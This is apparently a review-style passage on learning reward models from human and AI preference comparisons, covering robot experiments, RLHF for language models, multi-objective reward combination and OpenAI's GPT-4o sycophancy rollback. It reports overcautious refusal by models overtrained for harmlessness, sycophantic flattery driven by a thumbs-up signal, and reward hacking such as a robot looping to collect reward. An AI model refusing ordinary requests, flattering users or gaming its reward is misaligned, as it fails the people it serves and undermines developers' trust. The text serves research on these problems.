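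If people do look ahead, rare accidents may be easier to learn about than the earlier calculations suggest. Suppose a robot topples a vase in 0.1% of clips but speeds toward one in 2%. In 1,000 pairs of clips, a labeler who reacts only to broken vases sees a relevant difference in about 2, while one who also dislikes near misses sees one in about 40. A scripted teacher that adds up rewards ignores near misses, so tests with such teachers may understate what people can convey about rare dangers. This follows from the regret formula, but the grid-world study did not test it.

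### What happens when regret passes for reward

Most reward models still rely on summed rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that if the labels actually reflect regret, such a model learns an approximation of each action's advantage. An action's advantage is the best total reward still available after taking it minus the best total available before choosing. It is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action.

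An agent that uses exact advantages as rewards will still learn the right behavior. It may even learn faster, because each reward already reflects the long-term consequences of the action. Knox and colleagues offer this as one reason the usual method works well in practice even though it describes people's preferences poorly.

Errors in the learned advantages, however, can lead a robot to loop instead of finishing its task. In the charger example, a step toward the charger has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Suppose the reward model overestimates both by 1.5, giving 1.5 and −0.5. The robot then earns a total of 1 by stepping away and back, so it can collect unlimited reward by repeating this and never docking. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't rule out such a constant error. This error is harmless when all runs have the same length, but errors that differ between states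 can still lead the robot into such loops.

A simpler way to avoid the loops is for the agent to treat the learned numbers as advantages and always choose the action with the highest one. In the example, it would choose the step toward the charger, since 1.5 is more than −0.5. Knox and colleagues recommend this approach, though they conclude that treating advantages as rewards is not particularly harmful if the problem with loops is fixed. Their experiments on this point used synthetic answers generated from the regret formula, so they show the effects of the mistake if people follow that formula exactly.

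The mistake also makes it harder to infer a person's priorities from a reward model. Suppose an owner would give up 5 grams of collected dirt to save a vase, and a robot that breaks the vase has to sweep up the pieces when it could have collected another 3 grams. The advantage of breaking the vase is then −8, even though the owner values the vase at only 5. In a home where someone else sweeps up, a penalty of 8 would make the robot too cautious.

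### Teaching people to match the formula

Researchers can also change how people answer instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, without trying to alter what people wanted from the agent.

In the first experiment, people saw the regret or the summed reward of each clip on the screen, and their answers closely matched the intended formula. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating those numbers requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. In the second, people received training in one of the formulas before they began, and their answers again matched it closely. The third changed only the wording of the question. This moved answers toward the intended formula, but the effect was significant only for some formulas in some settings.

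Training is the most practical of the three, but it may not carry over to new tasks. When people had to apply their training to a different domain, their answers did not conform to one of the formulas. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the procedure was too tiring. Failure to carry over is a serious limitation because researchers can teach and check a formula only on a task whose reward they already know, and people would have to apply it to tasks whose reward nobody has written down.

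Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgment because they want the system to learn certain norms. For example, a labeler who dislikes reckless driving might reject every fast clip, including those where speed did no harm. The reward model would then learn a larger penalty for speed than the labeler's ordinary judgments imply.

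### Recent trials with people

Two methods described earlier have also had small trials with people. Yang and colleagues recruited 15 evaluators with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons on each of five Atari games. If all of these were used for training, each game had 750 labels, far more than the ten scripted labels per task in the main robot-arm experiments. *OPRIDE* scored higher than four other methods on every game. It reached 257 points on Breakout, against 154 for the next best method, and 13,535 on Q*bert, against 8,294.

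The evaluators were not the authors, so this trial is more informative about ordinary users than many other trials are. But it compares methods with each other, not people with a scripted teacher, so it can't be used to measure how much human error reduced performance. The scores also don't measure how often the 15 evaluators would have agreed about the same pair.

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on the simulated running robot with two of the authors as teachers. One was to prefer fast running and the other calm movement with little effort. Each answered 200 comparisons of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, spread over eight sessions. An agent trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR trained on both sets of answers and produced a policy that, judging by its movements,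 balanced the two preferences.

The study by Adikari and colleagues shows that a few hundred human answers can produce visibly different gaits, but it does not measure how well the compromise satisfied either teacher. All the clips came from the exploration phase before training, so the teachers never judged the gaits that resulted from their answers. Each teacher also had only one instruction to follow, so the conflict was between two people rather than within one person's judgment. Adikari and colleagues leave a larger study with independent participants to future work.

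### Letting people name the objectives

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) address conflicts within one person's judgment by asking about each objective separately. An annotator watches two complete robot trajectories and says which is better on each of several criteria, such as speed, safety or neatness. The criteria can come from a list, or the annotator can describe them in ordinary words. If one robot sets the table faster and the other handles the plates more gently, the annotator can record both without deciding which matters more.

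A single reward model learns from all of these answers. It takes the description of the criterion as an input, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same thing. It also takes everything the robot has observed up to each moment, so its scores can depend on the order of events.

The policy then learns to reproduce recorded actions, given the whole trajectory's score on each criterion. After training, the user requests high scores and the robot acts accordingly. In one simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg or slowly on the right one. The aim was to place it quickly on the right peg, a combination missing from the recordings.

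Across four real and two simulated tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used overall preferences or only a signal of success. This is good evidence that separate judgments can help on long tasks. But an annotator who judges a pair on three criteria gives three answers, so counting only the pairs understates the annotator's work.

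Unlike Pb-MORL and LEMUR's main version, the method doesn't need a list of objectives in advance. If a robot startles the cat, an annotator can add "calm around animals" as a criterion from then on. The annotator's answers still don't show how much speed they would give up for a calmer cat. If no behavior does well on every criterion, the user has to choose the trade-off when requesting scores. Torne and colleagues note that it can be hard to pick scores that produce the desired behavior and stay within the range of the recorded data.

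### How often people cannot choose

Conflicting objectives may lead a labeler to answer "can't tell", but Christiano and colleagues don't report how often contractors did so. For Atari, they asked contractors to give this answer only when truly confused. For the pendulum task, they expected many such answers simply because the pendulum would be off the screen. Adikari and colleagues also let their two teachers skip incomparable pairs but don't report how many they skipped.

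Without these numbers, it is unclear how much information about trade-offs the discarded answers contained. Even the total number of skipped pairs would not be enough to tell. Suppose the objectives conflict in 300 of 1,000 pairs, and the labeler skips 100 pairs. If the skips are unrelated to the conflicts, about 30 conflicting pairs are lost. If the labeler skips only conflicting pairs, 100 are lost, probably including the closest trade-offs. Researchers would have to ask why a labeler skipped a pair, or check afterwards whether each clip was better than the other on a different objective.

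Showing labelers some pairs twice would similarly help to separate mistakes from disagreement. Suppose each person has a settled opinion about every pair but presses the wrong key 5% of the time. The same person's two answers to a repeated pair would then match 90.5% of the time. Two people with identical opinions would match at the same rate, so if their answers matched only 75% of the time, their opinions would have to differ on about 19% of pairs.

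## Language models: experiments and deployed systems

Labelers for language models read text instead of watching clips, and they usually want an answer to be correct, useful, safe and not too long.

### From clips to answers

The labeler sees a prompt, such as a user's question, with two answers, and picks the better one. The reward model takes the prompt, any earlier conversation and one answer, and outputs a single number as the score. The language model, which is the policy, writes an answer piece by piece and receives the score once, at the end.

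*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this setup at the AI company Anthropic. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the summed rewards of a clip with one score for a whole answer. This removes two difficulties of DRLHP. The reward model is both trained and used on whole answers, so it never has to score single steps. Adding a constant to every score is harmless, because each answer gets one score regardless of its length. But a label still doesn't show which sentence of an answer led to it.

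DRLHP's agents started from an untrained policy, which was not worth preserving. A language model can already write, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

total reward = score − λ × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model's probabilities and those of the model it started from. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to labelers preferring the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. They suspected they could have left the penalty out. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used 0.005 or 0.01, depending on model size, and found the penalty useful for stabilizing training and reducing reward hacking. The settings aren't directly comparable, because Meta also rescaled the scores.

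### From thousands of comparisons to over a million

The number of comparisons grew quickly. Except for the first row, these counts come from *Llama 2*:

| Data | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| DRLHP, one Atari game | 5,500 |
| OpenAI, answers based on web search (WebGPT) | 13,333 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 43,966 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 122,387 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 |
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 |

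Meta's total is about 258 times DRLHP's budget for a game, and each comparison takes longer. Meta's answers averaged 234 tokens (word pieces), so a pair is roughly 350 words. At 240 words a minute, reading a pair takes a minute and a half, and reading the whole set takes about 35,000 hours. *Llama 2* reports that even at this size, the reward models were still becoming more accurate with more data.

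As in DRLHP, the timing of the comparisons matters. Meta collected new ones every week because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate when an improved language model starts to write different answers. To test whether fresh comparisons improve helpfulness, Bai and colleagues trained one model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mix of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

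More recent experiments are hard to place on this scale. One from 2026, described below, used 1,800 labels, all produced by programs. Others from the same year based their rewards on automatic checks or written grading criteria and needed no comparisons.

### Helpful against harmless

Bai and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, and the other answer was treated as better in training. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, they agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time.

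The researchers then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 42,000 comparisons. They varied the share about harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the rest were about helpfulness. Models trained on only one kind of comparison got far fewer than half of the other kind right, which is worse than guessing, so they had learned something close to the opposite of what the other labels required. This makes sense because a good plan for a bank robbery is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

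A single reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. In a related test, giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

This result supports using a single score, but it doesn't show that the score can balance competing goals. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model may first identify the type of request and then score the answer accordingly. Similarly, the owner of the robot vacuum might judge every kitchen clip by dirt and every living-room clip by vases. One network can learn both rules because the clip shows which room it is. The hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe causes trouble only when the input doesn't reveal which criterion applies.

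When Bai and colleagues trained language models on the scores, they had trouble balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, and "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score.

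The data made this worse because workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful answer. The later turns therefore contained few good responses to a harmful request, such as explaining the harm and trying to talk the person out of it. This is the same problem as with the vacuum cleaner that almost never avoids the vases, because labelers can't favor behavior they never see. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained the language model on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also recommended that future labelers pick the best answer instead of the worst.

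### Separate reward models

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because it expected a single model to have trouble with both. Labelers followed different guidelines for each goal and rated on a four-point scale how much better the chosen answer was. Training required a larger score gap for clearer preferences, which recovers some of the information that a plain comparison loses.

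The percentages of correct predictions on new comparisons were:

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety, "significantly better" | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" | 64.6 | 80.7 |

Each model did best on its own goal. *Llama 2* suggests that the conflict between the goals may make it harder for one reward model to learn both, so that two separate models have an easier task. The results are only weak evidence for this. The helpfulness model had also trained on many safety comparisons, so it was fairly close to a single model for both goals, and it came within 1.7 points of the safety model on safety. The safety model was much weaker on helpfulness, but only about 10% of its training data concerned helpfulness.

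Meta chose between the two scores instead of taking a weighted sum. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was on a list of risky ones or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. On an unlisted prompt, an answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.14 for safety therefore gets 0.14, while one with 0.9 and 0.16 gets 0.9. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Unsafe answers that it missed could still earn a high reward for being helpful if the prompt wasn't on the list.

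The labels had little influence on where this line fell. Meta removed every pair in which the labeler had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also find safer answers better. The remaining data can't show when a labeler would accept some risk for a more useful answer.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) asked labelers to rank the same two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question of how to become a serial killer, one answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model. The language model is then trained to maximize reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In effect, it trains on reward − λ × cost, where λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The weight λ changes during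 training because no fixed score can represent a limit on average harm.

### One reward model per principle

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate reward model for each of 12 principles (the paper lists 13), including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness. Another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, provided the labels by judging every pair of answers on each principle separately. For comparison, Williams trained a single reward model by the procedure of *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a language model chooses the better answer according to a broad principle drawn from a written list.

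Crowdworkers made 4,238 comparisons between the two versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model and preferred the one trained on separate principles by a large margin. In another 4,281 comparisons, a version whose separate reward models were based on GPT-2-medium, a much smaller and older language model, did about as well as the one trained on a single, larger reward model.

This is direct evidence for splitting up the criteria, but the split also added information. Every pair received a label for each principle, so the same number of pairs would produce about twelve times as many labels. Williams also trained twelve reward models on ordinary labels to check whether using many models could alone explain the gain, but discusses only the comparison with a single model. The advantage also shrank as the language models grew, and Williams suggests that the method may help less with the largest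 ones.

Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score and the median. With GPT-2-medium, the differences between the methods were indistinguishable from noise. In theory, the choice between a weighted sum and the lowest score can matter a lot, as in the two-room robot example. It matters little if answers that do well on most principles also do well on the others, and some of Williams's principles were strongly correlated. The result may therefore depend on the choice of principles.

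Separate scores also exposed a fault in the data. When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, so people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer. This preference would have been hard to find with a single score. A developer who notices the negative weight can set it to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels.

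### Choosing which objective to ask about

Labeling every pair of answers on every objective is expensive. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question. With their method, OGC-DPO, a labeler might compare two answers on truthfulness but never on helpfulness. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

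To choose questions, the program compares the language model's current preference with an estimate of the answer for each objective. Suppose the model prefers answer A with 70% probability, and the estimates are 75% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness. The gaps are 5 and 50 percentage points, so the question about harmlessness should change the model more. The program then multiplies each gap by a measure of how much the resulting update would differ from those already collected for that objective.

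Each run used 1,800 labels, 300 in each of six rounds. Vu and colleagues tested three language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on sets of two, four and five objectives. Public reward models supplied the labels and also scored the results, so they played the part of scripted teachers. These are the scores for the largest language model, with the average over all objectives first and the worst objective second:

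| Way of choosing questions | Two objectives | Four objectives | Five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.37 / 5.43 | 79.69 / 76.50 | 69.46 / 52.98 |
| ActiveDPO | 8.56 / 1.58 | 79.63 / 76.65 | 69.41 / 52.88 |
| APO | 8.61 / 1.96 | 79.80 / 76.70 | 69.45 / 53.10 |
| OGC-DPO | 10.72 / 6.74 | 80.01 / 76.99 | 69.55 / 53.03 |

OGC-DPO had the highest average score in all nine combinations of model and objectives, and the highest score on the worst objective in seven. The gains were often large with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, but small with four or five, where some were no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations.

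Part of the advantage may come from covering more pairs. ActiveDPO and APO label each chosen pair on every objective, so with two objectives they cover 150 pairs per round, while the other two methods can cover up to 300. With two objectives, random choice did better on average than both ActiveDPO and APO for all three language models.

Some earlier methods leave out pairs on which the objectives disagree. When Vu and colleagues excluded these pairs and used the same budget on others, the average score fell in all nine settings. Without the exclusion, conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of the program's selections with two objectives, 29% to 44% with four and 58% to 80% with five. The selection rule makes this likely, because if one objective favors A and another favors B, the language model's preference can't match both, so at least one gap remains.

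In one example of an informative conflict between the objectives, a user asks for help with a phishing website. One answer declines but offers guidance on collecting data legitimately, and scores 11.8 for helpfulness and 12.3 for harmlessness. The other only refuses, and scores −5.1 and 18.5. The first answer therefore scores about 17 points higher on helpfulness and about 6 points lower on harmlessness. Other conflicts are trivial, such as those between two refusals with slightly different wording.

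DRLHP's labels don't record such disagreements. The results suggest that these pairs are worth keeping when each label is for a specific objective. The results don't show that separate labels work better than overall ones, since no method in the test combined the objectives into a single preference.

### Several rewards in one training run

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and measures how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up for each answer before making this comparison.

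Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards together before normalizing them loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two checks, each worth one point. If the first answer passes neither check and the second passes one, the normalized values are −0.71 and 0.71. The values are the same if the second answer passes both checks. GDPO instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer passes both.

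This doesn't help with a pure trade-off, where every answer in a group passes exactly one of the two checks. All the totals are then equal, so GRPO provides no training signal. With equal weights, the two normalized rewards are opposite and cancel out, although Liu and colleagues write that their method would still distinguish such answers.

Separate normalization also puts the rewards in a common unit. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, notes that otherwise a reward with a large spread can dominate the sum even when the others have substantial weights. However, the common unit doesn't reflect anyone's priorities. If one of 16 answers fails a check, its normalized value is −3.75, but if eight fail, each gets −0.97. The rare failure therefore counts almost four times as much as the common one, and a check that every answer in the group passes has no effect.

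GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the experiments. On a tool-use task, a small language model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that searches for information.

The mathematics experiments are more relevant to competing objectives. They used one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both methods, the models quickly learned to write short answers, but at first they gave fewer correct ones. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect.

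Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the results on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, were:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
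| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this condition, changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect. Like Meta's switch, the condition puts one goal ahead of the other, which works because the reward applies to a complete answer. Liu and colleagues' rewards all came from automatic checks, so their experiments show that separate and accurate rewards can still produce the wrong balance. They did not test the effect of errors in a learned reward model.

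Many open-ended tasks have no automatic check, so some developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that single scores must fail because they always leave out some aspect of quality, and that a rubric's structure in itself protects against reward hacking. The second claim goes too far, because the training algorithm still has to combine the criteria. In the mathematics experiments, an easy criterion crowded out a harder one even though they were separate.

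*Rubricon* (2026) generates rubrics automatically. In its experiment, a language model with 9 billion parameters trained on 1,204 health questions and was tested on 500 others using expert-written rubrics. The model did better than one trained on rubrics from another generator at every point tested. This shows that rubric quality matters, but the experiment didn't include a reward model learned from comparisons.

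### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

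A made-up example shows how this can happen even when the primary signal has no fault. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 1 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 1.8 to 1.6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.9 to 1.7.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used in release decisions measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could easily reward the same flattery as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the user results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

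In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. It is unclear how much that data contributed to the sycophancy, because each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, and OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

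OpenAI was using several signals, so the case isn't a good example of what goes wrong with a single reward model. It is better evidence that having separate signals doesn't solve the problem of how to weight them. The company doesn't say which signals came from learned reward models and which from written criteria or automatic checks, or how many comparisons it used.

### Why simulated agents are a poor guide

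DRLHP's reward model started with no knowledge of the task. A reward model for language usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of text about danger, rudeness and good advice. Meta started its reward models from chat models to make use of such knowledge. The reward model then has less to learn from comparisons, as was the case in MORAL after it had learned from demonstrations. This may be why one large reward model could learn both helpfulness and harmlessness.

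Language models also make rare events easier to find, because people can ask for them, which they can't do with an untrained robot that might nearly hit a vase. Anthropic's workers could ask for harmful answers, and almost half of the first 86,000 comparisons came from such attempts. But this helps only with dangers that someone has thought of and tests for. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process.

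The labels also differ. A DRLHP labeler makes one overall judgment of everything that matters in a clip. Bai and colleagues, Meta, and Vu and colleagues told the labeler which criterion to apply. LEMUR's experiments partly did the same by giving each teacher its own priorities. Good results with such labels don't show how well a reward model would learn a trade-off that people make in their heads.

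A fair test would give the same labelers the same pairs and the same number of questions, asking for an overall verdict in one condition and separate verdicts in the other. Each set of labels would then be used to train a reward model of the same size and a language model with the same algorithm. Williams's experiment comes closest, but a language model produced its labels, and it used more labels for the separate principles. Since the advantage shrank with larger models, the test would also need to cover a range of model sizes.
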